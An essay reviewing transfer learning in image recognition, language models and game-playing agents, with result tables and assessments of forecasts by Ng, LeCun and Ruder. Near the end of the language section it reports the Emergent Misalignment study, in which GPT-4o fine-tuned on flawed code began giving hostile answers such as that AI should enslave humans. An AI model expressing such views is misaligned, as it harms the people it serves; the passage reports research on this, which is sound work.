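Fine-tuning beat training from scratch in 189 of Kornblith's 192 combinations of network and dataset, but sometimes by very little. The best network distinguished 196 car models with 93.3% accuracy after pretraining and 92.7% without it. For 100 types of aircraft, the figures were 89.0% and 88.8%. Both datasets have fewer than 10,000 training images, so a shortage of data does not guarantee that transfer helps much. Telling one saloon car from another probably depends on details that are rarely needed to tell ImageNet's categories apart.

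Pretraining can also save time without lowering the final error. He, Girshick and Dollár (2018) trained object detectors from scratch on COCO, a dataset with about 118,000 training images. These detectors could match ones pretrained on ImageNet when given six to nine times the standard training schedule of about 12 passes through the data, according to *Momentum Contrast for Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2019).

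The later paper's own figures show the gap closing. COCO's main score is stricter than VOC's, so the numbers are lower:

| Training on COCO | From scratch | Pretrained on ImageNet | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard schedule | 31.0 | 38.9 | 7.9 |
| Twice as long | 36.7 | 40.6 | 3.9 |

On smaller datasets such as VOC, a detector trained from scratch may never match a pretrained one, even with longer training. After 23 passes through about 16,500 training images, a detector trained from scratch scored 60.2 and a pretrained one scored 81.3.

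*Transfusion*, a 2019 paper by Raghu and colleagues, found that ImageNet pretraining, by then routine in medical imaging, did little for accuracy on two large medical datasets. Much smaller networks performed about as well as standard ImageNet architectures.

Transfer had mixed results in character recognition. In *Inter- and Intra-domain Knowledge Transfer for Related Tasks in Deep Character Recognition*, Kooverjee, James and van Zyl (2020) pretrained networks on one set of handwritten digits and fine-tuned them on another. These networks started ahead of networks trained from scratch, but the advantage disappeared after two passes through the data. Networks pretrained on digits and fine-tuned on letters ended up slightly worse than networks trained from scratch, a mild case of negative transfer. Kooverjee et al. mention an earlier study of Latin and Chinese characters in which transfer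 helped every time.

Most of these results can be explained by how much the network can learn from the new task alone. VOC has too few images for a detector to learn good features from them alone, so pretraining greatly lowers the final error. COCO has enough, so pretraining mainly shortens training. Kooverjee and colleagues report that Kornblith's study found an average 17-fold speed-up, which is useful even where final accuracy barely changes.

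Dataset size alone does not explain Yosinski's gain from transfer, since his 645,000 pictures were more than COCO offers. But his two tasks were nearly the same, so the network had in effect trained on twice as many relevant pictures. Going from ImageNet to COCO changes the task as well as the pictures. A network can learn to name the object in a photograph without learning much about its exact position or outline, and a detector needs both. Kaiming He and colleagues found that pretraining on ImageNet labels gave no clear advantage over starting from scratch when the task was to locate people's joints.

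### Billions of tagged photographs

In 2017, Sun and colleagues had used software rather than people to label their 300 million images. Mahajan and colleagues (2018), at Facebook, used Instagram photographs and treated users' existing hashtags as labels. Hashtags cost nothing but are unreliable, since someone may tag a photograph of a beach with their dog's name.

*Unsupervised Pre Training of Image Features on Non Curated Data* (Caron, 2019) reports that pretraining on billions of images with this kind of information surpassed pretraining on ImageNet. The returns were diminishing, however. *Scaling and Benchmarking Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning* (Goyal, Mahajan and colleagues, 2019) notes, as Sun and colleagues had concluded, that even with hundreds of millions of images, performance rose only with the logarithm of the amount of labelled data.

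Hashtags also come from people, and many image collections have none. Self-supervised learning would remove the need for human labels if it could produce equally good features.

### The gelato wager

Alexei Efros, a computer-vision researcher at Berkeley, had been surprised that ImageNet pretraining helped R-CNN at all, because the two sets of labels were so different. He wondered whether the labels mattered or whether the network had simply profited from more pictures. Malik, a co-author of R-CNN, made a bet with him on 23 September 2014. Efros (2023) gave the terms in a talk:

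- The deadline was 23 September 2015, the first day of autumn.
- By then, some method had to match or beat R-CNN at detection on PASCAL VOC.
- The method could not use any extra human annotations, such as ImageNet labels, for pretraining.
- If one did, Malik would buy Efros a gelato with one scoop of chocolate and one of vanilla.

Efros took part in one of the attempts, with Doersch and colleagues. They cut a small square patch from a photograph and a second one from one of the eight positions around it, and the network had to work out which position the second patch came from. Someone who recognises a cat's ear and a cat's nose can tell which goes above the other, so they expected the task to force a network to learn about objects and their parts. They used photographs from ImageNet without the labels.

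The network could also get the answer by shortcuts. Lines and textures often continue from one patch to the next, so Doersch and colleagues left a gap between the patches and shifted each a little at random. The network then used a flaw in camera lenses, which shrink one colour slightly towards the centre of the image. The coloured fringes this leaves let it estimate where on the lens a patch had been, without recognising anything in the patch. The researchers fixed this by removing colour information. The finished network placed 38.4% of patches correctly, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

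They put this network into R-CNN in place of the one trained with ImageNet labels. It scored 46.3 on VOC 2007, above the 40.7 for R-CNN without pretraining but below the 54.2 that Efros needed. *Unsupervised Learning of Visual Representations using Videos* (Wang and Gupta, 2015), another attempt from the same spring, learned from patches tracked through videos. It reached 46.2 in one setting on VOC 2012, but scores on VOC 2012 and VOC 2007 are not directly comparable. No method met the terms in time, and Efros acknowledged in his talk that he had lost.

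### When pretraining without labels caught up

The date of the eventual success depends on how one reads the wager, which mentions only R-CNN's performance. A revised version of the Doersch paper reports 61.7, well above R-CNN's 54.2, with a larger network, a newer detector and a rescaling technique from November 2015. On a literal reading, someone therefore met the terms within months of the deadline. But Efros had wanted to find out whether the labels mattered, and they still did, since the same larger network scored 68.6 with ImageNet labels.

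On the fairer comparison, in which both sides have the use of equally modern networks, it took until 2019. In 2017, *Transitive Invariance for Self-supervised Visual Representation Learning* came within about 4 points by linking views of objects across many videos. A year later, *Unsupervised Feature Learning via Non-Parametric Instance-level Discrimination* (2018) reported the best score yet without labels, but ImageNet pretraining had benefited even more from the newer network:

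| Year | Pretraining without labels | Score | Score with ImageNet labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015, before the deadline | Position of patches | 46.3 | 54.2 |
| 2015 or soon after | Position of patches, larger network | 61.7 | 68.6 |
| 2017 | Objects in videos | 63.2 | 67.3 |
| 2018 | Telling individual images apart | 65.4 | 76.2 |
| 2019 | Momentum Contrast | 74.9 | 74.4 |

The detectors and training settings differ from row to row, so only the two scores within a row are comparable.

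In May 2019, Goyal and colleagues wrote that the hope of pretraining without labels overtaking pretraining with them was still unfulfilled, and mentioned that a researcher had bet gelato on it happening. They claimed that a network pretrained to solve jigsaw puzzles made from photographs had matched one pretrained on ImageNet labels at VOC 2007 detection. He and colleagues published a comparison that November in which the best jigsaw result was 1.3 points behind its labelled counterpart, and no earlier method without labels had matched labelled pretraining on the usual VOC score.

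Momentum Contrast, or MoCo, the method of He and colleagues, gives the network a different exercise. Two random crops of the same photograph, with altered colours, go through the network and come out as two lists of numbers, q and k₊. The network has to pick out k₊ as the match for q from among thousands of lists, k₁ to k_K, that come from other photographs. Training reduces

loss = −log [ exp(q·k₊/τ) / Σ exp(q·kᵢ/τ) ]

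where the sum runs over k₊ and all the others, q·k measures how similar two lists are, and τ is a constant that sets how sharply the loss distinguishes between them. The loss is small when q is much more similar to its match than to anything else.

The exercise works better with more photographs to choose from, but recomputing thousands of lists of numbers at every step would take too much memory. MoCo stores up to 65,536 lists from recent steps. Old lists would soon be out of date if they came from the main network, which keeps changing, so MoCo produces them with a second copy that moves only a thousandth of the way towards the main network at each step. When the copy moved a tenth of the way, accuracy on ImageNet dropped from 59.0% to 55.2%, and when it matched the main network at every step, training failed.

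MoCo's advantage over ImageNet labels was only half a point on the usual VOC score, but it was 7.4 points when a box had to overlap the true one by three quarters. The difference may arise because training on ImageNet labels teaches a network to name an object but not to locate it precisely. Around the same time, *Data-Efficient Image Recognition with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2019) reported scores of 76.6 without labels and 74.7 with them, though each score came from the network that did best with that method. MoCo still trailed ImageNet labels on one VOC task, assigning every pixel to a category.

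Efros's side of the wager is *confirmed late*. It came true a few months after the deadline on the literal terms and about four years after it on the fairer ones. Neither man is on record as giving a probability, so a Brier score can't be calculated.

Using far more images helped less than one would expect from the argument about free data. When He and colleagues moved from ImageNet's 1.28 million images to 940 million from Instagram, the VOC score rose from 74.9 to 75.6. They took this as a sign that their method was not fully using the data. The kind of image also mattered. Goyal and colleagues found that 14 million ImageNet images, which mostly show single objects, worked as well as 100 million general photographs from Flickr when the new task was to recognise objects. For recognising scenes, one million of the Flickr photographs worked as well as the 14 million ImageNet images.

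### Image pretraining in 2025 and 2026

By 2025, many of the strongest general-purpose image models were pretrained without category labels. Meta's DINOv3, released that August, learned from about 1.7 billion images without labels. Google's SigLIP 2, also from 2025, learned mainly by matching images with the text that accompanied them on the web. That text comes from people, as Instagram's hashtags did, but they didn't have to write it specifically to train models. Both models use transformers instead of convolutional networks.

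ImageNet accuracy has become a weaker guide to transfer as pretraining methods have multiplied. MoCo was an early sign. A simple classifier on its fixed features, using a standard network, reached 60.6% on ImageNet, lower than any of the 16 networks that Kornblith and colleagues compared. But for most kinds of detection, the same features worked better than those learned from ImageNet labels. The correlation of 0.99 that Kornblith and colleagues found applied to networks that had all learned from the same labels in the same way.

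ImageNet accuracy is also a less reliable predictor of performance on practical tasks. Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023) tested ImageNet networks on six datasets collected to solve real problems, such as identifying animals in camera-trap photos. On several of them, higher ImageNet accuracy did not consistently bring better results. Someone choosing a pretrained model for X-rays or satellite images would do better to test a few candidates on a sample of those images than to rely on their ImageNet scores.

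## Transfer in language

By 2014, computer-vision researchers routinely started from a network trained on ImageNet. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds programs to classify text, translate it or answer questions about it, had nothing comparable until 2018. Until then, most reused only a network's first layer, and attempts to reuse more layers gave discouraging results.

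### Word vectors

The first layer of a language network replaces each word with a list of numbers called a word vector. Word2vec, a method from 2013, learns these vectors from unlabelled text through a simplified form of word prediction. Words that occur in similar contexts, such as "tasty" and "delicious", therefore get similar vectors. Researchers downloaded the vectors, put them into the first layer of a new network, and trained the other layers from scratch.

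Starting a network with pretrained word vectors, such as those from word2vec, raised scores by two or three percentage points on most tasks with little training data, according to NLP researcher Sebastian Ruder in *NLP's ImageNet moment has arrived* (2018). He compared it to giving an image network only edge detectors. A word2vec vector is the same in every sentence, so the network still had to learn from its labelled examples which meaning of "bank" a sentence uses and how "not" changes the meaning of the words after it.

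A year earlier, Ruder (2017), in *Transfer Learning*, had asked why language had no ready-made features as good as those in vision. He suspected that language lacked a task as broadly useful as recognising objects. He named language modelling (predicting the next word) as the closest candidate, but thought such a general task was out of reach for now.

### Copying layers between language tasks

Mou, Meng and colleagues (2016), in *How Transferable are Neural Networks in NLP Applications?*, copied layers from a network trained on one language dataset to a network for another, much as Yosinski and colleagues had done with images. Each of their two experiments used one large source dataset and two small target datasets, one for the same task as the source and one for a different task.

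- In the first experiment, an LSTM learned from 550,000 examples whether a film review was positive or negative. The targets were MR, which has 8,500 training examples of the same task, and QC, which has 4,800 questions to sort by the type of answer they need, such as a number or a place.
- In the second, a convolutional network learned from 550,000 pairs of sentences whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The targets were SICK, with 4,439 pairs and the same three answers, and MSRP, with 3,575 pairs that either do or do not mean the same thing.

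Every network started with word2vec vectors, so the baseline already included the kind of transfer that everyone used. The table gives the accuracy on each target in per cent:

| Layers copied from the source | MR (same question) | QC (different) | SICK (same question) | MSRP (different) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.1 | 90.8 | 70.9 | 69.0 |
| Word vectors, fine-tuned | 78.3 | 92.6 | 71.0 | 69.9 |
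| Word vectors and inner layers, fine-tuned | 81.4 | 90.4 | 76.3 | 68.8 |
| Word vectors and inner layers, frozen | 78.8 | 55.6 | 70.0 | 66.4 |
| Always giving the most common answer | 50.0 | 22.9 | 56.9 | 66.5 |

Copying the inner layers raised accuracy by five or six points when the task stayed the same. When the task changed, accuracy fell slightly, by less than the usual variation between runs. The copied layers were of little use for a different task. When they were frozen, accuracy on QC dropped from 90.8% to 55.6%, and accuracy on MSRP was no better than if the network had given the same answer every time. Training on both tasks at once did not help on QC or MSRP either.

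Mou and colleagues reread a well-known 2008 paper by Collobert and Weston, which had reported gains from sharing a network among several language tasks. They found that word vectors accounted for nearly all of the improvement, while the other tasks added 0.04 to 0.21 percentage points.

Mou and colleagues concluded that transfer depends much more on similarity of meaning in language than in vision. They reasoned that pixels are raw signals, so nearly every image task needs the same low-level detectors, while words carry meaning from the start. An equally good explanation of the results is that a network can learn to tell praise from complaint without tracking whether a sentence mentions a place or a number. There is some evidence for this, since the best network for SICK came from only the second pass through the source data, when accuracy on the source task was still rising. But the film-review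 experiment showed no such effect, and Mou and colleagues had no explanation for the difference.

They had tested only labelled source tasks, so it remained possible that a broader task would produce more useful layers.

### Predicting words as a general task

Ruder argued for language modelling in 2018 on the grounds that a network must learn a lot to predict text well. To continue "The service was poor, but the food was", for example, it must have learned which words describe food and that "but" introduces a contrast. Like other forms of self-supervised learning, language modelling also needs no human labels.

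Labelled datasets are smaller than unlabelled ones, and models can learn misleading patterns from them. Ruder cites a finding about SNLI, the collection of sentence pairs that Mou and colleagues used as a source for transfer. A program could classify about 67% of the pairs from the second sentence alone, because the people who wrote them tended to produce contradictions by adding a negation.

Transfer eventually worked when researchers trained a network to predict words in a large amount of unlabelled text and then fine-tuned the whole network on the target task, as image researchers already did with networks trained on ImageNet. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights in small steps, so that training on a few hundred labelled examples doesn't erase what the network learned from millions of sentences.

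In 2015, Andrew Dai and Quoc Le at Google tested whether pretraining helped an LSTM classify film reviews. Its error was 13.5% when they trained it from scratch, 10.0% when they started from word2vec vectors, and 7.6% when the network had first learned to predict the words of reviews. But those reviews were the same kind of text as the target task, and Ruder notes that it remained unclear whether one pretrained language model would be useful for many tasks.

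### ELMo, ULMFiT, GPT and BERT

Researchers answered that question in 2018 with four systems. ELMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, used fixed features. Two LSTMs, one reading forwards and one backwards, produced a vector for each word that depended on the rest of the sentence, and other researchers fed these vectors into their existing systems. On SQuAD, which tests whether a program can find the answer to a question in a paragraph, adding the vectors raised the score from 81.1 to 85.8 out of 100.

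Howard and Ruder (2018), in *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification*, fine-tuned the whole network instead. *Low Resource Text Classification with ULMFit and Backtranslation* (2019) sets out the three phases of their method, ULMFiT:

1. A three-layer LSTM learns to predict words in Wikipedia articles.
2. The same network continues to predict words, now in unlabelled text from the target task, such as film reviews.
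3. A new classifier on top learns from the labels. The earlier layers are frozen at first and join in one after another, and the closer a layer is to the input, the smaller its steps.

Howard and Ruder used the same network with nearly all the same settings for six classification tasks, and report that it outperformed systems designed specially for those tasks. On most tasks, it made 18–24% fewer errors than the best earlier system. The error rate on film reviews fell to 4.6% for the average of two models. The 2019 study's rerun of the published code gave somewhat worse results.

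ULMFiT also greatly reduced the need for labelled data. With 100 labelled film reviews, Howard and Ruder matched a network trained from scratch on 100 times as many. This result depended on the second phase, in which the network also trained on 50,000 unlabelled reviews. Without those, it matched a network trained from scratch on about ten times as many labelled reviews.

OpenAI's GPT replaced the LSTM with a transformer, which until then had mainly been used for translation. It had 117 million parameters and was pretrained to predict words in about 7,000 books. After fine-tuning, it set new records on 9 of 12 tasks. When OpenAI trained the same network on the tasks without pretraining, its average score fell from 74.7 to 59.9. Because nothing else changed, this is clear evidence that pretraining helped.

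In October 2018, Google released BERT, which learns to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides. On GLUE, a collection of language tasks, BERT averaged 80.5, compared with 72.8 for GPT. GLUE includes the paraphrase dataset that Mou and colleagues called MSRP. Their networks had reached about 69% with or without transfer, while the smaller version of BERT reached 86.7% on held-out examples from the same dataset. BERT was a far larger network, so not all of the gain came from transfer.

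Mou and colleagues suggested that networks may not transfer between language tasks with different meanings. As a general limit, this is *refuted*, but their measurements still hold for narrow, labelled source tasks.

### From fine-tuning to examples in the prompt

GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in February 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters and learned from 8 million web pages. OpenAI tested it without fine-tuning. It set records on seven of eight language-modelling datasets, but answered only 4.1% of the questions correctly in one test of factual knowledge.

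Google's T5, from October 2019, treated every task as producing text from text. To translate a sentence, a user put "translate English to German:" in front of it. To classify a sentence, the model wrote the category's name. The largest version, with 11 billion parameters, set records on 18 of 24 tasks after fine-tuning. On SuperGLUE, a harder successor to GLUE, it scored 88.9, just below the human score of 89.8. It set no records in translation, possibly because its pretraining text was almost entirely English.

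Fine-tuning still required a labelled dataset and a training run for each task. In 2020, OpenAI showed with GPT-3 that users could often do without both. To classify film reviews, a user writes a few of them into the prompt, each followed by "positive" or "negative", then adds a new review and lets the model continue the text. The model's parameters don't change, so the examples have no effect on the next user's request. This probably works because web pages and books are full of lists and repeated patterns, so training a model to predict the next word also teaches it to continue them.

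GPT-3 scored 71.8 on SuperGLUE with 32 examples per task in the prompt, compared with 69.0 for a fine-tuned BERT and about 89 for the best fine-tuned system. It did no better than chance on one of the SuperGLUE tasks, deciding whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. In 2020, prompting was much more convenient than fine-tuning, but considerably less accurate than the best fine-tuned systems.

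### Predictions by Ng, LeCun and Ruder

Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at Baidu, gave a tutorial in December 2016 at NIPS, one of the two main machine-learning conferences. The abstract of Ng (2016), *Nuts and Bolts of Building Applications using Deep Learning*, does not mention transfer learning, but Ruder attended the conference and recorded Ng's prediction about it. According to Ruder's *Transfer Learning*, Ng expected transfer learning to be the next driver of commercial success in machine learning, after supervised learning (training on labelled examples). *Highlights of NIPS 2016* adds that Ng ranked it above unsupervised learning (training without labels) and reinforcement learning (learning from rewards). Ng drew the forecast as a chart with unlabelled axes, so it gives no date or amount.

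Ng's prediction was right about the direction. Chatbots and coding assistants, among the best-known commercial uses of machine learning today, are pretrained models that companies adapt to many tasks. His ranking is harder to defend, because these models do most of their learning without labels. Transfer learning and unsupervised learning turned out to be parts of one method. Ng had rated unsupervised learning more highly a few months earlier in a talk, *Nuts and Bolts of Applying Deep Learning*, where he put it in a group of methods that might be the future of AI but produced almost none of the value in industry at the time.

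Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, used his keynote at the same conference to argue for learning without labels. He compared intelligence to a cake in which unsupervised learning is the bulk, supervised learning is the icing, and reinforcement learning is the cherry (Synced, *Yann LeCun Cake Analogy 2.0*, 2019). His slides base the comparison on how much a machine has to predict in each case (LeCun, 2017). An occasional reward provides a few bits for some samples, a human label provides between 10 and 10,000 bits per sample, and predicting one part of the input from another provides millions, although LeCun warned that these bits are unreliable. By October 2019, he was calling the bulk of the cake self-supervised learning (LeCun, 2019).

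For language, LeCun's prediction is *confirmed*. Chatbot developers first train a model to predict unlabelled text, then fine-tune it on a much smaller set of example answers, and then apply reinforcement learning. These stages correspond, in order, to the cake, icing and cherry in LeCun's analogy. However, since the first reasoning models appeared in 2024, reinforcement learning has had a considerably larger role than the analogy gave it.

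LeCun's figure of millions of bits per sample does not fit text. A model that chooses among about 50,000 tokens gets at most 15.6 bits from each one, or some 32,000 bits from a passage of 2,048 tokens. LeCun's main example was predicting future frames of video. In the abstract of his NIPS keynote, *Predictive Learning*, he wrote that the main technical difficulty is that the world is only partially predictable. Language models largely avoid this problem because they can give a probability to every possible next token, whereas nobody can list every possible next frame. His broader claim, that predictive models of the world are the key to common sense and significant progress, is *undecided*.

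Ruder's 2018 prediction is the most precise of the three. He thought it "very likely" that within a year NLP practitioners would download pretrained language models instead of word vectors, just as people in computer vision started from ImageNet models. BERT came out a few months later, and by mid-2019 most leading results on language benchmarks came from fine-tuned models of this kind. The prediction is *confirmed* for research. It is less certain whether most people who built language software had switched by then, since nobody seems to have counted them.

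Since GPT-3, many users have sent prompts to a model on a company's servers instead of downloading it. Ruder also expected that a single language model would be poorly suited to some tasks, such as following the characters in a story, and that most common-sense knowledge would have to come from sources other than text. Both expectations are *refuted* in their general form, because current chatbots follow stories and answer most everyday common-sense questions without a separate store of such knowledge.

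None of the three men gave a numerical probability, so Brier scores can't be calculated. In 2017, Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, made a more specific forecast about transfer.

### Transfer as an amount of extra data

Test scores depend on the test, which makes it hard to compare the benefit of pretraining from one task to another. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, measured it in units of data instead. They trained transformers to predict Python code, some from scratch and some after pretraining on 24 billion characters of English text. They then asked how much more Python a network trained from scratch would need to match a pretrained network of the same size. They called this amount the effective data transferred, D_T, and found that

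D_T = k·(D_F)^α·N^β

- *D_F* is the amount of Python used for fine-tuning, in characters.
- *N* is the number of parameters, without embeddings.
- *k*, *α* and *β* are fitted constants. For transfer from English to Python, they are 19,000, 0.18 and 0.38.

For a network with 40 million parameters and 300,000 characters of Python, N^β is about 774 and (D_F)^α is about 9.7, so D_T is about 142 million characters. Pretraining on English was worth roughly 475 times as much Python as the network had for fine-tuning. The table shows how this changes with more Python or a larger network:

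| Parameters | Python for fine-tuning | Effective data transferred | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 million | 300,000 characters | 142 million characters | 475 |
| 40 million | 3 million characters | 215 million characters | 72 |
| 400 million | 300,000 characters | 341 million characters | 1,140 |

These values come from the fitted formula and are approximate. For the first row, Hernandez and colleagues read a ratio of about 1,000 off their measured curves, twice what the formula gives. Rounding in the constants explains at most about a fifth of the gap.

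The ratio shrinks as the fine-tuning data grows because α is well below 1. Since β is roughly twice α, a tenfold increase in parameters raises D_T about as much as a hundredfold increase in fine-tuning data. This suggests a cheap test for someone deciding whether to collect more data. They could fine-tune a model on 1% and 10% of their current data, compare models of different sizes on the full set, and estimate whether a larger model would help as much as more examples.

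The kind of pretraining text made less difference than Hernandez and colleagues had expected. They replaced half of the English with code in other programming languages, and for the smallest amounts of Python this increased the transfer about tenfold. For the 40-million-parameter network with 300,000 characters of Python, the fitted constants imply only about a fourfold increase. They concluded that training on Python itself is much better where enough of it exists.

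Some of the apparent transfer could have come from snippets of Python hidden in the English text. To check, the researchers added Python amounting to 0.3% of the text, about enough to explain how well the larger networks performed without fine-tuning. If hidden Python had been the whole explanation, the effective data should have doubled. It rose 4.5-fold, so they attributed most of the effect to English.

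Pretraining could also hurt performance. When networks with a million parameters were trained on more than 100 million characters of Python, those trained from scratch did better than those pretrained on English. Hernandez and colleagues called this ossification, reasoning that pretraining leaves the parameters in a state from which a small network has trouble recovering. They had done little tuning for this case and thought large networks might behave differently.

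The formula holds only when fine-tuning data is scarce, and they tested it on a single target, Python. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) uses a different one:

loss = (A·p^(−α) + G)·f^(−β) + E

Here p is the number of pretraining tokens plus one, f is the amount of fine-tuning data, and the other letters are constants. G stands for a gap that no amount of pretraining can close. Setting the loss with pretraining equal to the loss without it shows that pretraining multiplies the fine-tuning data by

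[(A + G) / (A·p^(−α) + G)]^(1/β)

(The paper prints the fraction upside down, which would make pretraining always harmful.) The factor cannot exceed [(A + G)/G]^(1/β). If G were a quarter of A + G and β were 0.5, even unlimited pretraining would be worth no more than 16 times the fine-tuning data. As the fine-tuning data grows, the ratio shrinks in the 2021 formula but stays the same in the 2024 one.

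### Recent evidence on languages and tasks

T5's pretraining was nearly all in English, but developers now usually pretrain on many languages at once. For *ATLAS*, Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025) ran 774 training experiments and measured how much training on one language helps with another, for every pairing of 38 languages. Languages that share a script or a family tended to help each other most, and the benefit was often larger in one direction. *ATLAS* estimates that doubling the number of languages requires a model 1.18 times as large and 1.66 times as much text to keep performance the same. That is 17% less text for each language, so text in one language partly substitutes for text in another.

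Facts transfer less well than grammar and vocabulary. *ECLeKTic* (Goldman, Shaham and colleagues, 2025) collected questions whose answers were in a Wikipedia article in one language, with no equivalent article in 11 others. The eight models tested often answered correctly in the article's language but failed when asked the same question in another.

Transfer between tasks depends on the training method as well as the subject. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 models that had been given further training to reason. Most that had become good at mathematics had not improved correspondingly in other fields. In a controlled comparison using the same mathematics problems, a model trained by reinforcement learning also improved in other fields, while one fine-tuned on worked solutions often lost general abilities. The comparison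 covered one model family, but it is a reason to be careful about assuming that skill in mathematics carries over.

Narrow training can also have broad, unintended effects. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time on selected questions unrelated to programming, saying for instance that AI should enslave humans. The effect disappeared when the researchers kept the same code but changed the training examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer-security class.

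## Transfer between games and from simulation to robots

By 2019, people who worked with photographs or text usually started from a pretrained network. In reinforcement learning, where a program called an agent learns by trial and error from rewards such as points in a game, most researchers still trained a new network for every task. DeepMind's AlphaZero used the same method to learn chess, shogi and Go, but trained a separate network for each. An agent that trains on a single game sees so little variety that it can memorise what to do, and training it on a second game can erase what it learned on the first.

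### How an agent memorises a game

Most researchers tested their agents on the Arcade Learning Environment, a collection of old Atari games. They trained and tested each agent on the same game, so the scores did not measure how well an agent could handle situations it had not trained on.

An agent can do surprisingly well on such a test without using the screen. *Gotta Learn Fast* (Nichol, Pfau and colleagues, 2018) describes a program that tries button presses, records which sequences earned the most reward, and replays the best ones increasingly often. It scored 1,904 on levels of the video game Sonic the Hedgehog. PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that does use the screen, scored 1,489 with the same amount of practice.

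Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) tested directly for memorisation in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*. They built Procgen, a set of 16 games with levels randomly generated by software, and trained agents on a fixed sequence of levels from each game. In most of the games, the agents became competent at the first several levels, but tests on randomly drawn levels showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

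### How many levels it takes

Nichol and colleagues used 58 Sonic levels and kept 11 for testing. The test levels mostly had familiar objects and scenery in new layouts. An agent could practise on each test level for a million steps, or about 18 hours of play. Reaching the end of a level was worth 9,000 points, with up to 1,000 more for speed.

| Algorithm | Trained only on the test level | Pretrained on the other 47 levels |
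|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1,489 | 3,128 |
| Rainbow | 2,749 | 2,969 |

Pretraining doubled PPO's score but raised Rainbow's by only 8%, and the best score with pretraining was 14% higher than the best without it. Four people who practised for two hours on the training levels and then played each test level for an hour averaged a score of 7,438.

A public competition on new Sonic levels had similar results. According to OpenAI's *Retro Contest* (2018), 229 teams submitted agents, and the best scored 4,692 out of a possible 10,000. The first- and third-place teams fine-tuned pretrained networks. The runner-up, which scored 4,446, trained from scratch after finding that pretraining lowered its score.

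Forty-seven levels may simply have been too few. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, could vary the number freely with CoinRun, a game in which a character runs past obstacles to a coin at the far right. Their software generates as many levels as anyone wants. They trained agents for the same number of steps on level sets of different sizes and tested them on new levels, without further practice. The table gives the percentage of levels completed:

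| Training levels | Small network, training levels | Small network, new levels | Larger network, training levels | Larger network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

The larger network needed about 8,000 levels to bring the gap between its performance on training levels and new ones below one percentage point, while the smaller network still had a gap of 1.7 points at 16,000. On Procgen, agents needed as many as 10,000 levels. Generalizing to new levels was much harder in randomly generated mazes. Agents trained on 16,000 mazes completed 99% of those mazes and 87% of new ones, and the gap closed only at around 100,000 mazes.

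An agent that scores as well on new levels as on its training levels may still play badly. In a harder version of CoinRun, agents trained on 6,400 levels scored 11.7 on those levels and 11.4 on new ones, but agents trained on unlimited levels scored 15.9.

By 2019, the best agents could handle unseen levels of some fairly complicated games. In a contest using the three-dimensional game Obstacle Tower, the winning agent climbed an average of 19.4 floors in towers it had never seen. Unity's *Announcing Obstacle Tower Challenge Winners and Open Source Release* compares this with experienced human players, and reports an average of 15 floors for people who did not play video games.

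### Randomised simulation for robots

In the CoinRun study, agents also did better on new levels when Cobbe and colleagues covered random parts of the screen with coloured rectangles. The researchers noted that this closely resembles domain randomisation, a robotics method from 2017.

Real robots are slow and can damage themselves while learning, so researchers prefer to train in a simulator. But no simulator gets friction, weight and lighting exactly right, and a network may come to depend on the errors. Domain randomisation addresses this by varying these properties at random throughout training, ideally over a range wide enough to include real-world conditions.

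OpenAI applied the method to a five-fingered robot hand, which learned in 2018 to turn a block to a requested position and in 2019 to handle a Rubik's cube. All the training took place in simulation, and the software widened the range of random variation as the network improved. A conventional algorithm chose which faces to turn, so the network only had to carry out the moves. The real hand solved the cube in about 60% of attempts, but in only 20% when the cube was scrambled as thoroughly as possible. This was a striking result for transfer from simulation to reality, but it provided little evidence about transfer from one task to another.

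### Does variety make features transfer?

The results for levels, mazes and the robot hand have a common explanation. A network trained on a few examples can rely on shortcuts that happen to work on them. With enough variety in the training data, the shortcuts fail and the network has to learn more general features, which should also be more useful in new settings.

*Understanding RL Vision*, an article from 2020, proposes a related idea called the diversity hypothesis. It concerns features that people can interpret, such as a detector for coins or enemies. These tend to arise if, and only if, the training data varies enough at the corresponding level, for example in the position of objects. To test this, the researchers trained CoinRun agents on different numbers of levels, and two of them judged how many of each network's features made sense:

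| Training levels | New levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

Each figure is an average over two agents, and the figures for features are also averaged over the two researchers who judged them. Their judgments were subjective, and for one of the agents trained on 100 levels, one researcher called 52.5% of the features interpretable while the other called only 8.75% interpretable. The article calls the hypothesis "highly unproven".

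If the idea is right, variety in training helps an agent generalise only across the features that vary. CoinRun's levels differ in layout but use a small set of images. Consistent with this, the network's middle layer learned to detect objects, while its early layers seemed mostly to have memorised patterns of colour. The coin's position doesn't vary either, and agents trained on the standard game tend to keep running to the right even when the coin is somewhere else.

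Lack of variety would explain why features learned from Atari games transfer so poorly, since each game has much the same graphics and layouts every time. ImageNet's photographs vary in lighting, angle, background and subject, and features learned from them transferred well. But new CoinRun levels come from the same generator as the training levels, so the CoinRun and Procgen results are strong evidence that variety improves performance on new levels of the same game, and only indirect evidence that it helps on new tasks.

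### Learning a second game without losing the first

An agent also has to keep what it has learned. When a network trains on task A and then on task B, the training on B adjusts parameters to reduce the error on B, including parameters that A depends on. Performance on A can then collapse, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

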